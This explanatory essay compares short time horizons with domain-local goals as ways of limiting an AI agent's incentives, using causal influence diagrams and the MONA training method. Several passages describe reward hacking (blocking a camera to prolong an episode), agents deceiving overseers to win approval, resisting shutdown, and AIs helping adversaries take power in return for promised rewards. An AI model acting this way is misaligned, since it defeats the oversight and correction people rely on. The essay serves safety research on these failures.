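# Why short time horizons limit an agent's incentives in a way that spatially local goals do not

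## Two ways to limit what an agent cares about

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by how well their expected results serve a goal. A designer can limit that goal in time, so that the agent cares only about what happens before some moment, or in space, so that it cares only about what happens in some region, system or field of work. AI safety researchers have proposed both limits, often together, as ways to give a capable machine less reason to interfere with the rest of the world. The two limits work differently because effects can cross the edge of a region in both directions but cannot travel backward in time.

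Take a program that runs a tomato greenhouse. It sets the heating, the lamps and the vents, and it can also send email and spend money. Suppose its goal is to have as many tomatoes as possible, anywhere in the world, one hour from now. Next year's harvest is then worth nothing to it. Or suppose its goal is to have as many tomatoes as possible in this one greenhouse, for as long as the glass stands. Now next year matters a great deal, and the town down the road is worth nothing. ("Cares about" is shorthand here for what the program's score depends on. It implies no feelings.)

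Engineers already build controllers that plan only a short way ahead, for reasons unrelated to safety. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tomato greenhouse run by a planner that looks one hour ahead, because looking further would take too much computation. The planner finds the settings that best balance fruit growth against running costs over that hour, applies the first five minutes of the plan, and then plans again. Tomatoes need 40 to 60 days to develop, so the planner counts the cost of light and heat now but leaves out most of the fruit they help produce later. It gives that later fruit no weight, positive or negative. Over 25 simulated days, it earned an average of €0.063 of fruit revenue per square metre, compared with €0.222 for controllers with longer foresight.

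### Utility, horizon and domain

A complete history of the world, *w*, specifies the value of every variable at every moment. A utility function assigns a number to each possible *w*, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

An agent's *horizon* is the last moment whose events matter to it. An agent has horizon *h* if *U*(*w*) = *U*(*w*′) whenever the histories *w* and *w*′ agree on everything up to *h*, even if they differ later. If *h* is near, the agent is short-horizon, or *myopic*.

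A goal's *domain* is the region, system or set of variables it covers. The domain can be something other than a place, such as a company's accounts or the positions on a chessboard. A goal is *domain-local* if *U*(*w*) = *U*(*w*′) whenever *w* and *w*′ agree on every variable inside the domain at all times. Any variable outside the domain is an *outside variable*. A domain-local goal has no time limit unless someone adds one.

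The two definitions have the same form. Each discards part of the history and scores the rest. Any difference in the incentives they create must come from how the discarded and scored parts affect each other.

Many systems gradually reduce the weight of future rewards instead of ignoring everything after a cutoff. They use a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, and add up the rewards of successive steps as *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps. One of the greenhouse controllers with a longer horizon had γ = 0.995 and five-minute steps, which gives 200 steps, or about 17 hours. Unlike a true horizon, this discounting never reduces a weight to zero. A tomato 50 days away still has a weight somewhat below 10⁻³¹. A grower can ignore a weight that small, but an argument that needs it to be exactly zero fails, because a large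 enough reward could make up for it.

The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "time-limited myopic" for agents with "a time discount rate of zero", meaning that γ is 0 and only the present step counts. In economics, a discount rate of zero means the opposite, that the future counts in full. The post also distinguishes *reward*, which the training environment provides, from *utility*, which the agent itself tries to maximize. The definitions above concern utility. Training usually comes in *episodes*, stretches of activity whose reward shapes the agent's behavior within them. Short episodes may produce an agent with a short horizon, but they do not have to.

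### Ends, means and the case for a small goal

An agent can value something for itself or as a means to something else. The greenhouse program doesn't value carbon dioxide for itself, but it pumps the gas in because it helps tomatoes grow. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the standard term *instrumental goals* for things an agent pursues as means. When a designer limits an agent's goal, the limit directly changes only what the agent values for itself, and may or may not reduce the number of things it values as means.

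Safety researchers worry mostly about the means an agent would use to achieve its goal. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's often-quoted line, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot that wants only to deliver coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if it doesn't value existing for its own sake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) extends this reasoning from shutdown to any change of goal, arguing that the present goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. An agent is *corrigible* if people can change its goal through proper channels without resistance, and many goals give an agent a reason to resist. An AI that has only partly learned the intended goal may already have a reason to avoid further updates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized such cases into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some means, such as survival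 and resources, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

An agent with little at stake may have little reason to fight its operators or gather power, so a small goal looks like a natural remedy. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out that survival is useful to the coffee robot only until its task is done. They are concerned instead about what they call broadly-scoped goals, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations.

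*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) questions the worry behind the remedy. It splits Bostrom's thesis into three claims: that power would raise the chance that an agent reaches its goal, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't establish the third. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Some of the support for this view is thin. In one chat, GPT-4o declined to give everyone tumors for the sake of cancer research, but a model's answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do. The point about the bank is sound, though, since an agent that has a reason to seek power may still decide against it because of its other goals. Even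 so, a designer who doesn't expect a catastrophe may prefer a machine that has no reason to avoid being switched off.

### Definitions that run the limits together

The usual definition of myopia on the forums where this debate takes place comes from *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019; evhub is the screen name of the researcher Evan Hubinger). Under this definition, a myopic agent looks for the best answer to the one question in front of it and ignores long-term consequences, which sounds like a limit in time. But in the same sentence, evhub suggests building such an agent with a block that prevents "any optimization outside of that domain". That sounds like a limit on subject matter, and it applies to the agent's search for plans instead of its utility. A limit on subject matter need not limit time, because a question on a narrow topic can have an answer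 that takes a century to play out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, deliberately combines the limits. He defines a *task* as a goal that leaves nothing more to gain once the AI has worked on a limited region of space, for a limited time, and with limited effort. A set of his design principles, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, also limits the knowledge the job requires.

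The bound on effort is needed because a goal can be small in both space and time and still call for unlimited effort. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom is ordered to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. If the order had a deadline of one o'clock, the goal would be limited in space (one cauldron) and in time, but the broom would still cause a flood. It can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, since its eyes might deceive it, so each further bucket slightly raises the probability of success. Letting the broom stop when that probability reaches, say, 95 percent solves the problem.

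Yudkowsky's list has separate entries for myopia, which limits subtasks to those whose effects have short timespans, and "domaining", which limits the machine to reasoning within one field of knowledge at a time. Despite its name, domaining doesn't restrict what the machine values, so it differs from giving the machine a domain-local goal. A program with a domain-local goal about one greenhouse could know a great deal about the electricity market.

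Combining the limits makes sense for a cautious builder, who wants every bound available, but it makes each limit harder to understand. Suppose a task-limited greenhouse program leaves the power grid alone. It may have run out of time or permitted effort, or the grid may have fallen outside its domain. Its good behavior does not show which limit was responsible, or whether that limit would hold without the others. In a comment under evhub's post, Abram Demski considered the time limit alone. He wrote that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the remaining half second.

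### How to read a causal influence diagram

To compare the limits one at a time, it helps to draw what affects what. A *causal influence diagram* does this for a situation with a decision-maker in it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in an online introduction to the method, use a Mr Jones who wants green grass. Their diagram has three nodes:

- Rain is a *chance* node, drawn with rounded corners. Jones does not choose it.
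- The sprinkler is a *decision* node, a rectangle.
- The greenness of the grass is a *utility* node, a diamond. It is what Jones is trying to increase.

A solid arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second if everything else stayed fixed. Solid arrows run from rain to grass and from sprinkler to grass. The dashed arrow from rain to sprinkler represents information, since Jones sees the weather before deciding whether to turn the sprinkler on. The best policy is to turn it on when it is dry, and when it rains the choice makes no difference.

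Missing arrows also matter. No arrow runs from the sprinkler to the rain, because the sprinkler doesn't affect the rain. Jones would like it to rain but can't make it happen. The arrows can never form a loop. If two things affect each other over time, as a shop and its customers do, the diagram needs a separate node for each of them at each date, with every arrow pointing from earlier to later. For example, an arrow runs from the sprinkler today to the grass tomorrow but not back, because greening the grass tomorrow has no effect on the sprinkler today.

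Another three-node diagram shows how a means appears in such a drawing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a system that picks posts for a user and earns its score from clicks. Posts affect clicks directly. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

posts → opinions → clicks

Opinions are a *mediator* here, a variable through which the decision affects something else. The score does not include them, but the system may still score higher by changing them, for instance because an agitated user is easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, or *control incentive* for short, meaning a reason to influence a variable because doing so changes the agent's utility. It can exist only where arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. Jones has no control incentive over the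 rain because no arrows lead from Jones's decision to the rain.

The method is useful because it needs no numbers. If no route exists, no control incentive exists, however powerful the agent is and however strong the other effects are. Such a conclusion is a *structural guarantee*. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that someone must already know which arrows belong in it.

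### Control and neglect

An agent can damage a thing without having any reason to control it. The definition of a control incentive excludes such side effects. Even if every optimal policy changes a variable in the same way, the agent has no control incentive over it unless the change affects utility. For example, the greenhouse program with a one-hour goal might pick all the fruit and leave the vents open, so that frost kills the plants overnight, even though its goal did not concern the night.

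*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) has a term for each of the two dangers. A part of the world is *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily bring about harm there, and *stable* if unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do so. A puzzle box is both, because it opens at once under the right pressure on the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. When something is both manipulable and stable, taking away an agent's reason to control it removes most of the danger. Farquhar and colleagues guess that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, though they add that nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is. A tomato crop in winter is clearly not stable. Anyone who relies on a limited goal to protect something therefore needs assurance both that the agent has no reason to steer it and that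 it can survive an agent that ignores it.

To compare the two limits on the first assurance, we ask whether an agent with a short horizon keeps any reason to control what happens after the horizon, and whether an agent with a domain-local goal keeps any reason to control what lies outside the domain. For the greenhouse, the first question is about next year's harvest, and the second is about the gas supplier, the power grid and the owner who might sell the land. Both answers depend on whether any causal arrows lead from what the goal leaves out back to what it covers. The wording of the goal cannot settle this, since, as Farquhar and colleagues warn, leaving a variable out of the reward is not enough when that variable interacts with others that remain in it.

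## Why a short horizon removes reasons to control later events

If the greenhouse program's goal stops at one o'clock, the program has no reason to do anything for the sake of what happens at two. The argument has three premises:

1. Every variable has a time.
2. No arrow runs backward in time, so a cause is never later than its effect.
3. Utility depends only on variables at or before the horizon, *h*.

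No arrow runs backward in time, so every path out of a variable *X* later than *h* leads only to variables at least as late as *X*. Utility depends on nothing that late, so no such path reaches it. Changing *X* therefore cannot change utility, and the agent has no reason to control *X*.

The first premise holds only if the diagram has a separate node for each time. The power grid at half past twelve can affect the tomatoes at one, but the grid next year can't, and a single node for the grid would combine the two.

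The designer also has to be right about when the horizon is. Suppose the program's score is the number of tomatoes that the owner writes in a ledger at five o'clock. Then the horizon is five o'clock, and the program has a reason to influence what the owner writes. A designer who wants a horizon of one o'clock has to base the score on the actual number of tomatoes at that time, or on a count that somebody makes by then.

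The designer doesn't have to do anything to make causes come before their effects. A ledger entry made at five o'clock tells us something about the tomatoes at one. But Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that although information can flow both ways along a causal arrow, influence flows only forward. If the score is the real count at one o'clock, forging the ledger at five changes the evidence about that count but can't change the score.

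### Defining a reason to control something

To turn this argument into a theorem, we need an exact definition of a reason to control a variable. The definition should count only the influence an agent's own decision can have. Otherwise Mr Jones would have a reason to control the rain, which he can't affect, just because he would gain from power over it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proposed such a definition in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. They noted that under an earlier definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. Everitt and colleagues use the same restriction in their instrumental control incentive.

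An agent's decision can be split into two copies, one that affects the world only through the variable *X* and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has a control incentive on *X* if changing only the first copy would change its expected utility.

In symbols, let *X*_d be the value *X* would take if the agent made the decision *d*. Let *U*(*X*_d) be the utility the agent would get if *X* took that value while its actual decision stayed the same. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes, and π\* is an optimal policy. In the 2020 version, a control incentive on *X* exists if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some observation *o* that the agent might make and some alternative decision *d* for which

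E[*U*(*X*_d) | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*],

where E means the expected value when the agent follows π\*.

Some made-up numbers show how the test works. At noon, the program can turn the heater on or leave it off, and its score is the fruit grown by one o'clock. With the heater on, the greenhouse is at 24 degrees by half past twelve and has grown ten grams of fruit by one. With it off, the greenhouse is at 16 degrees and grows eight grams. The program therefore turns the heater on.

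If the heater stays on but the greenhouse has the 16 degrees it would have had with the heater off, the score drops to eight, so the program has a control incentive on the temperature. The heater also burns fuel, which leaves less in the tank tomorrow morning. If the heater stays on but tomorrow's tank has the fuel it would have had with the heater off, the score is still ten. The program therefore has no control incentive on tomorrow's fuel level, even though its decision changes that level.

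### The path test and its proof

A diagram shows which variables can affect which, but not the exact effects. It *admits* an incentive if at least one way of filling in the effects and probabilities produces that incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path, which follows the arrows from tail to head, runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node.

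The proof has to show that there is no incentive without a path, and that every path allows one. Suppose first that no such path exists. Then one of two links is missing:

- If no path leads from the decision to *X*, another decision would leave *X* as it was. Replacing *X* with *X*_d replaces it with itself, so utility stays the same.
- If no path leads from *X* to utility, *X* may change, but nothing that affects the score changes with it.

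In both cases, *U*(*X*_d) equals *U* for every decision, so the two expected values are equal and the agent has no control incentive on *X*.

Now suppose that a path does exist:

decision → … → *X* → … → utility

The diagram admits a control incentive on *X* if the agent has one in at least one world that fits the diagram. In one world with these arrows, the decision is either 0 or 1, and each later variable on the path copies the one before it and ignores its other inputs. Every variable off the path has a fixed value, which is 0 for utility nodes. The agent's utility therefore equals its decision, so its only optimal policy is to choose 1. If the agent still chooses 1 but *X* takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, *X* and every later variable on the path become 0, and utility falls from 1 to 0. This change in utility means the agent has a control incentive on *X*.

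The safety argument relies on the first half of the proof, which shows that if no path exists, no incentive exists in any world that fits the diagram. The copying construction shows that no test based only on arrows could correctly rule out more incentives, since whenever this test fails to rule one out, some world with the same arrows contains it. The real world may still lack that incentive, because an arrow can represent an effect too weak to matter.

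A variable later than the horizon never has a path to the agent's utility, so the structure of the problem guarantees that the agent has no reason to control it. By contrast, a designer might expect a program with a longer horizon to leave the gas supplier alone because the program would gain too little from bribing it. That argument depends on the size of the gain, so someone would have to check it again whenever gas became more expensive or the program became more persuasive.

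### Four steps with a horizon of two

Suppose the greenhouse program acts four times. At each step *t*, it takes an action *A*ₜ, the greenhouse is in condition *G*ₜ, and the step yields an amount of fruit *R*ₜ. Outside the greenhouse, a supplier charges a gas price *P*ₜ, which the program can influence by haggling over email. A new price takes one step to affect the greenhouse, because it determines how much gas the program can buy for the next step. The arrows are:

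- *A*ₜ → *G*ₜ → *R*ₜ, because the action affects the greenhouse and the greenhouse produces the fruit.
- *A*ₜ → *P*ₜ, because the program can haggle.
- *G*ₜ → *G*ₜ₊₁ and *P*ₜ → *P*ₜ₊₁, because conditions and prices carry over.
- *P*ₜ → *G*ₜ₊₁, because the price affects the next step's gas.
- *G*ₜ → *A*ₜ₊₁ and *P*ₜ → *A*ₜ₊₁, because the program observes both before it acts again.

With a horizon of two, utility is *R*₁ + *R*₂. The later yields, *R*₃ and *R*₄, stay in the diagram as ordinary variables. For the program's first action, *A*₁, the path test gives:

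| Step | Can carry a control incentive | Cannot carry one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *G*₁, *P*₁, *R*₁ | none |
| 2 | *A*₂, *G*₂, *R*₂ | *P*₂ |
| 3 | none | *A*₃, *G*₃, *P*₃, *R*₃ |
| 4 | none | *A*₄, *G*₄, *P*₄, *R*₄ |

The price at step 1 can carry an incentive because of the path *A*₁ → *P*₁ → *G*₂ → *R*₂. The price at step 2 can't, because it first affects the greenhouse at step 3. If all four yields counted, every variable in the table except *P*₄ could carry an incentive.

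The program can also have an incentive to control its own next action, *A*₂, since it may have a reason to set up that move. This table entry depends on how the diagram treats later decisions, because the theorem covers only diagrams with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to extend it. One holds the later decisions to fixed policies, which turns them into ordinary variables, as in the table. The other treats the agent's whole policy as a single decision, so it can't show which action an incentive belongs to. Under either treatment, nothing at steps 3 and 4 has a path to *R*₁ or *R*₂.

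### Cut-offs, discounts and episodes

Leaving later rewards out of the goal is different from giving them less weight. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, writes an agent's expected utility as a sum that allows for both:

E[γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + … + γʰ*R*ₕ]

Here *h* is the last step that counts and γ is the discount factor. Lowering *h* removes arrows into utility, while lowering γ keeps every arrow but makes later rewards count for less.

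Holtman uses the cut-off to design a planner with a short horizon. Before each action, the planner uses a learned model to project only the next *N* steps. Like the real greenhouse planner that looks one hour ahead, it carries out only the start of each plan before planning again, so it can keep acting forever.

Holtman expects three safety benefits. First, the planner will not develop new capabilities that become useful only after more than *N* steps, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret. Second, a mistake in the reward function about the far future does no immediate harm. Third, if people had to fight the planner, they could exploit its short-sightedness. The first two benefits follow from the time-order argument, as long as the system really chooses its actions this way. The third depends on how much the planner can do in *N* steps, because opponents who plan further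 ahead have an advantage only if they have time to carry out their plan.

A discount offers weaker protection, because a large enough reward can make up for a small weight. A limit on the size of rewards helps. With γ = 0.9 and every reward between 0 and 1, all the rewards from 100 steps away onward are together worth less than 0.0003. A designer may be able to ignore that amount, but only if they know the limit on rewards and are sure that a gain of 0.0003 could never decide between two actions.

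Growth can outweigh discounting. Suppose an agent can invest money that grows by 12 percent per step, and its reward is the amount it eventually spends. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of waiting multiplies the investment's discounted value by 0.9 × 1.12, or 1.008. Waiting makes the investment slightly more valuable, so the agent has a reason to keep accumulating money. With a cut-off at ten steps, only money spent within those steps counts toward the reward. This matters for safety because Bostrom expects many agents to pursue money and other resources as means to their goals.

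The end of an episode can also serve as a horizon, if the agent's utility includes only the rewards up to that point. Unlike Holtman's moving window, this limit stays fixed as the agent approaches it. At the start of a 50-step episode, the agent looks 50 steps ahead, and at the last step, only to the end of that step. A long episode therefore gives an agent a long horizon for most of its steps.

An episode may also end at an event instead of a fixed time, and the agent may be able to postpone that event. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulated world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera first, the episode continues and the agent can score again with a second box. The time-order argument applies only if *h* is a moment that the agent can't move.

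### MONA

Blocking the camera is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. This hack takes several steps, and the first earns no reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to remove the incentive for such multi-step hacks during training, even when the people overseeing the agent can't recognize them.

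In reinforcement learning, a training process rewards an agent's actions and adjusts the agent to earn more. At step *i*, the world is in state *s*ᵢ and the agent takes action *a*ᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest value of

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + the expected, discounted sum of all later rewards.

The later rewards make the agent plan ahead. They also give it a reason to block the camera now and collect the second reward later. A purely myopic method drops them and favors whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Such an agent would have no use for a first move that pays off only later, even a good one. MONA therefore adds a second term:

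*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model. The agent can learn to take a useful first step because the overseer sees its value in advance. It gets no extra reward for a first step whose value depends on a trick that the overseer hasn't thought of.

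The paper's main theorem applies the path test to this objective. When an ordinary agent takes action *a*ᵢ, it has a control incentive on the present state and reward and on every later state and reward. A MONA agent has one only on the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. For the ordinary agent, a path leads to each later reward:

*a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ₊₁ → … → *s*ⱼ → *r*ⱼ

The same arrows between states exist for the MONA agent, since its actions still affect the future. But later rewards no longer count toward the utility of action *a*ᵢ, and no arrows lead from them to anything that does. This structure guarantees that the MONA agent has no incentives on later states and rewards. It is slightly too strong to say that an agent has the remaining incentives, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

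Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version of MONA that looks *M* steps ahead and relies on approval beyond that. When the window is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can influence the agent indirectly. Suppose the greenhouse program always looks two steps ahead, so at step 1 it counts the fruit from steps 1 and 2. At step 2 it will count the fruit from steps 2 and 3, so it may save some gas for step 3. At step 1, the program therefore has a reason to stop its later self from saving the gas, because doing so would reduce the yield at step 2. Farquhar and colleagues find the effects of this indirect influence hard to predict, but think they are probably more benign than those of optimizing over the whole task.

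### What the approval term leaves open

MONA's agent still has a reason to influence the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may try to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well. The theorem rules out setting up a trick to win higher approval at a later step, but the agent can still try to deceive the overseer about its current step.

The overseer also has to give the approval before seeing what the action leads to. If the overseer watches the rest of the task and then approves the actions that earned a high reward, the later states affect the approval, and the agent again has a reason to control them. At the extreme, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. How to construct the approval is still an open question. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) begins to explore it by replacing exact approval with learned approximations.

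Outcomes can also shape the approval through the overseer's experience, even if the diagram has no arrow from the present action's outcome to the approval. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which the actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly, while the critic learns to predict the reward that will follow. The path test finds no control incentive for the actor on the reward, because the actor's utility is the critic's score. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to get more reward, because the critic adjusts its scores to match the rewards. This single-decision test is safe only when nothing else in the system adapts in this way. An overseer who learns from past outcomes which actions to approve could give a MONA agent a similar indirect interest in the future.

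Even when the approval meets these conditions, it can make a myopic agent behave like a far-sighted one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward expected from following the best possible policy after the action, the MONA agent's policy is optimal over the whole task. If the task's reward function favors a hack, so does this approval. The theorem about incentives would still hold, because the agent would be responding to its present approval. An overseer who approves actions only for reasons people understand and endorse would avoid this problem, but would also miss some excellent strategies that nobody understands.

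### Targets before the horizon and damage after it

The time-order argument rules out control incentives only for events after the horizon. In the four-step example, the program can have a control incentive on the gas price at step 1 when it chooses its first action, although the supplier is outside the greenhouse and the program places no value on the supplier. It can also have a control incentive on anything else that can affect the fruit before the horizon. A program with a one-hour horizon may have a reason to email the supplier, spend the owner's savings on gas or keep the owner from switching it off during that hour.

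A short-horizon agent can still cause harm after its horizon as a side effect, as when the program leaves the vents open and frost kills the plants. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. The paper counts an outcome as intended if another action would be just as good to the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Bob would have no reason to start a fire if he could get the insurance money without one, so he intended to get the money. Guaranteeing that Alice's car would be destroyed anyway would not change his mind, so he didn't intend to destroy it. The paper proves that this kind of intention has the same path test as a control incentive, so a short-horizon agent can't intend anything after its horizon, including any harm it causes there.

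*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, *impact incentive*, for an agent's tendency to influence something as a means or as a side effect. In the heater example, the program has an impact incentive on tomorrow's fuel but no control incentive.

A short-horizon agent can still carry out a long reward hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the setup for a hack may happen to earn a high reward in the short run. Once the setup is done, the rest of the hack may be short enough to fall within the agent's horizon. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, because a plan that looks good over a long period but is harmful should be hard to find by chance. This is plausible, but it depends on how common such plans are, which can't be determined from a causal diagram.

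## How the future can still matter to a short-horizon agent

A short horizon removes an agent's reasons to control later events. But people form expectations about those events today, and they pay and approve based on those expectations. An agent may also be able to make deals with its later selves, or to move the horizon. The argument from time order assumed that every variable has a time, that no cause comes after its effect, and that utility depends on nothing after the horizon. In some hard cases one of these premises is false, while in others all three are true and the agent still does things that a designer might have expected a short horizon to prevent.

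### Forecasts of later events

Suppose a seller wants as much money as possible by tonight and cares about nothing afterward. A buyer will pay for a used machine this afternoon: 100 if they expect it to last, 60 if they don't. Proper upkeep costs the seller 10. Faking it, with fresh paint and a forged service record, costs 5. If the buyer can't tell the difference, the seller ends the day with:

- 60 by doing nothing
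- 90 by doing the upkeep (100 − 10)
- 95 by faking it (100 − 5)

So the seller fakes the upkeep. Now suppose the buyer brings a mechanic who catches a fake with probability *p*, and the price drops to 60 if he does. Faking is then worth 95 − 40*p* on average, so real upkeep is better when *p* is above one in eight. With a decent mechanic checking, the seller will spend money today on a machine that runs for years, just as a far-sighted seller would.

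The arrows show why this happens:

upkeep → condition today → buyer's forecast → price

condition today → condition next year

In the causal diagram, no arrow leads from the machine's condition next year to today's price. Suppose the seller does the upkeep. If the machine breaks down next year just as it would have without upkeep, the seller still ends today with 90. If instead the buyer makes the same forecast they would have made without upkeep, the price is 60 and the seller ends with 50. The seller therefore has a control incentive on the forecast but none on how long the machine actually lasts, and all three premises hold.

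Once the mechanic has gone home, the forecast is fixed, so if the seller can then make 3 by swapping a good bearing for a worn one, the swap is worth doing. The seller will also sign any warranty the buyer likes, since the refunds would fall due after tonight. A buyer who understands the seller's horizon will give the warranty no weight.

MONA's far-sighted approval is a forecast of this kind, made by the overseer instead of a buyer. The agent has no more reason to use a strategy the overseer can't follow than the seller has to pay for a repair no mechanic can see. Farquhar and colleagues add that such strategies probably have other drawbacks too.

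Forecasts can also form a chain. Pay January's forecaster according to February's forecast, February's according to March's, and so on until the real outcome *Y* arrives years later. If every forecast is an honest best estimate, then

E_Jan[E_Feb[*Y*]] = E_Jan[*Y*],

so January's best guess at February's forecast is also January's best guess at the outcome. Nobody in the chain looks more than a month ahead, yet the first payment tracks a distant event. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests using such chains to get useful long-term work out of AIs that want only to score well in training and evaluation. The same essay warns that this could make the AIs easier for outsiders to sway with long-term incentives, and that gaming a long-term measure could do more damage. There is also the seller's problem at every link, because each forecaster gains by influencing the next one.

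A forecast can even give a long horizon to a system that appears to have none. A recommender might show whichever post is predicted to increase a user's activity most over the coming year. Each choice looks like a single step, but the company then collects data on how users respond to the new choices, retrains the predictor on it and repeats the process. Every round improves on the long-run results of the round before, which is a standard way of finding a far-sighted policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. The third premise is false for the recommender and its retraining taken together.

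### Promises from outsiders

Suppose a stranger emails the greenhouse program and offers a thousand tomatoes next month in return for the owner's bank password. A program with a one-hour horizon has no use for tomatoes that arrive next month. If the stranger instead promised them within half an hour, the program would have a reason to send the password as long as it believed the offer, even if the tomatoes never came.

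Promises of reward are harder to classify, because someone can give a reward long after the action that earned it. Redwood Research describes an adversary, human or AI, who promises an AI a high score later if it helps take power from its developers. The AI might well believe this if the adversary looked likely to win, since the winner would need almost no resources to keep the promise. Redwood also considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that an AI would help without receiving any such promise, because it expects whoever ends up in charge to later reward the actions that helped.

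Whether such a promise motivates the agent depends on what its utility counts. If it counts only the reward on record when the hour ends, a reward entered next year makes no difference. If it counts whatever reward this hour's actions ever receive, the agent's horizon is the last date on which anyone could change the record, which may be decades away even though the work takes an hour. An argument that assumed a one-hour horizon would then fail at the third premise. A developer might teach an agent to care about the second quantity by repeatedly revising old scores as results come in.

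### Bargains between decision points

An agent that acts many times is in some ways like a series of agents, each with its own horizon. In *IID vs Myopia*, Abram Demski describes this series with a weight *f*ₙ(*i*), which measures how much the *i*th reward counts in the agent's *n*th decision. At the short-sighted extreme, *f*ₙ(*i*) is 1 when *i* = *n* and 0 otherwise. If the weights don't depend on *n*, all the decisions serve one goal. Demski suggests calling an agent myopic when the weights do depend on *n*, so that its decisions serve different goals.

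Agents that want different things can often trade. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, and Demski worries that decision points might bargain their way to every available one. If they did, the agent would behave as though it had a single set of weights. To see why, suppose that each decision cares only about its own reward, *r*ₙ, and that λₙ is the influence decision *n* has in the final bargain. Together they maximize

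λ₁*r*₁ + λ₂*r*₂ + λ₃*r*₃ + …,

which is the utility of one agent with a long horizon. A myopic agent therefore has to leave some Pareto improvements untaken.

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger give a simple test case in *Open Problems with Myopia*. In each episode an agent can press a button, which earns it +1 now and costs the next episode's agent 10. If they all press, everyone after the first gets −9. If they all refrain, everyone gets 0. Nearly all of them would gain 9 from a pact not to press. But consider what one agent gets, given what its predecessor did:

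| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −9 | +1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both columns. *Causal decision theory* tells an agent to judge an action only by what the action causes. The present agent can't change what its predecessor has already chosen, so a causal agent presses. It also can't trade with its predecessor for not pressing, because anything it offered in return would have to travel back in time.

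Other agents use *superrationality*, the idea that agents who think alike will choose alike, so an agent's own choice is evidence of what the others do. Let *q* be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice as the present agent. Pressing is worth 1 − 10*q*, and refraining is worth −10(1 − *q*). Refraining is better when *q* is above 0.55, which two copies of one program would easily exceed. The first agent in the line has no predecessor and would lose by refraining, so the reasoning works best for agents that don't know they are first.

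All three premises hold here. The next agent's reward has no path to the present agent's utility, so the present agent has no control incentive on it. The present agent protects that reward anyway because it is superrational and acts on correlations as well as causal influence. The definition of a control incentive covers only causal influence. Xu and Hubinger care about this because they see refraining as a model of deception, in which an AI gives up reward now so that some later version of it does better.

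They list five things that a deliberately "dumb" decision theory should do, and causal decision theory does three of them. It defects against copies of itself, cheats on deals that rest only on correlation, and refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which an agent is asked to pay because of what would have happened in a different case. It may also meet the fourth requirement, which is never to wonder who or when it is. It fails the fifth, which is never to turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Agents that honor deals based on correlation do better on many problems, so a causal agent can gain by becoming one of them.

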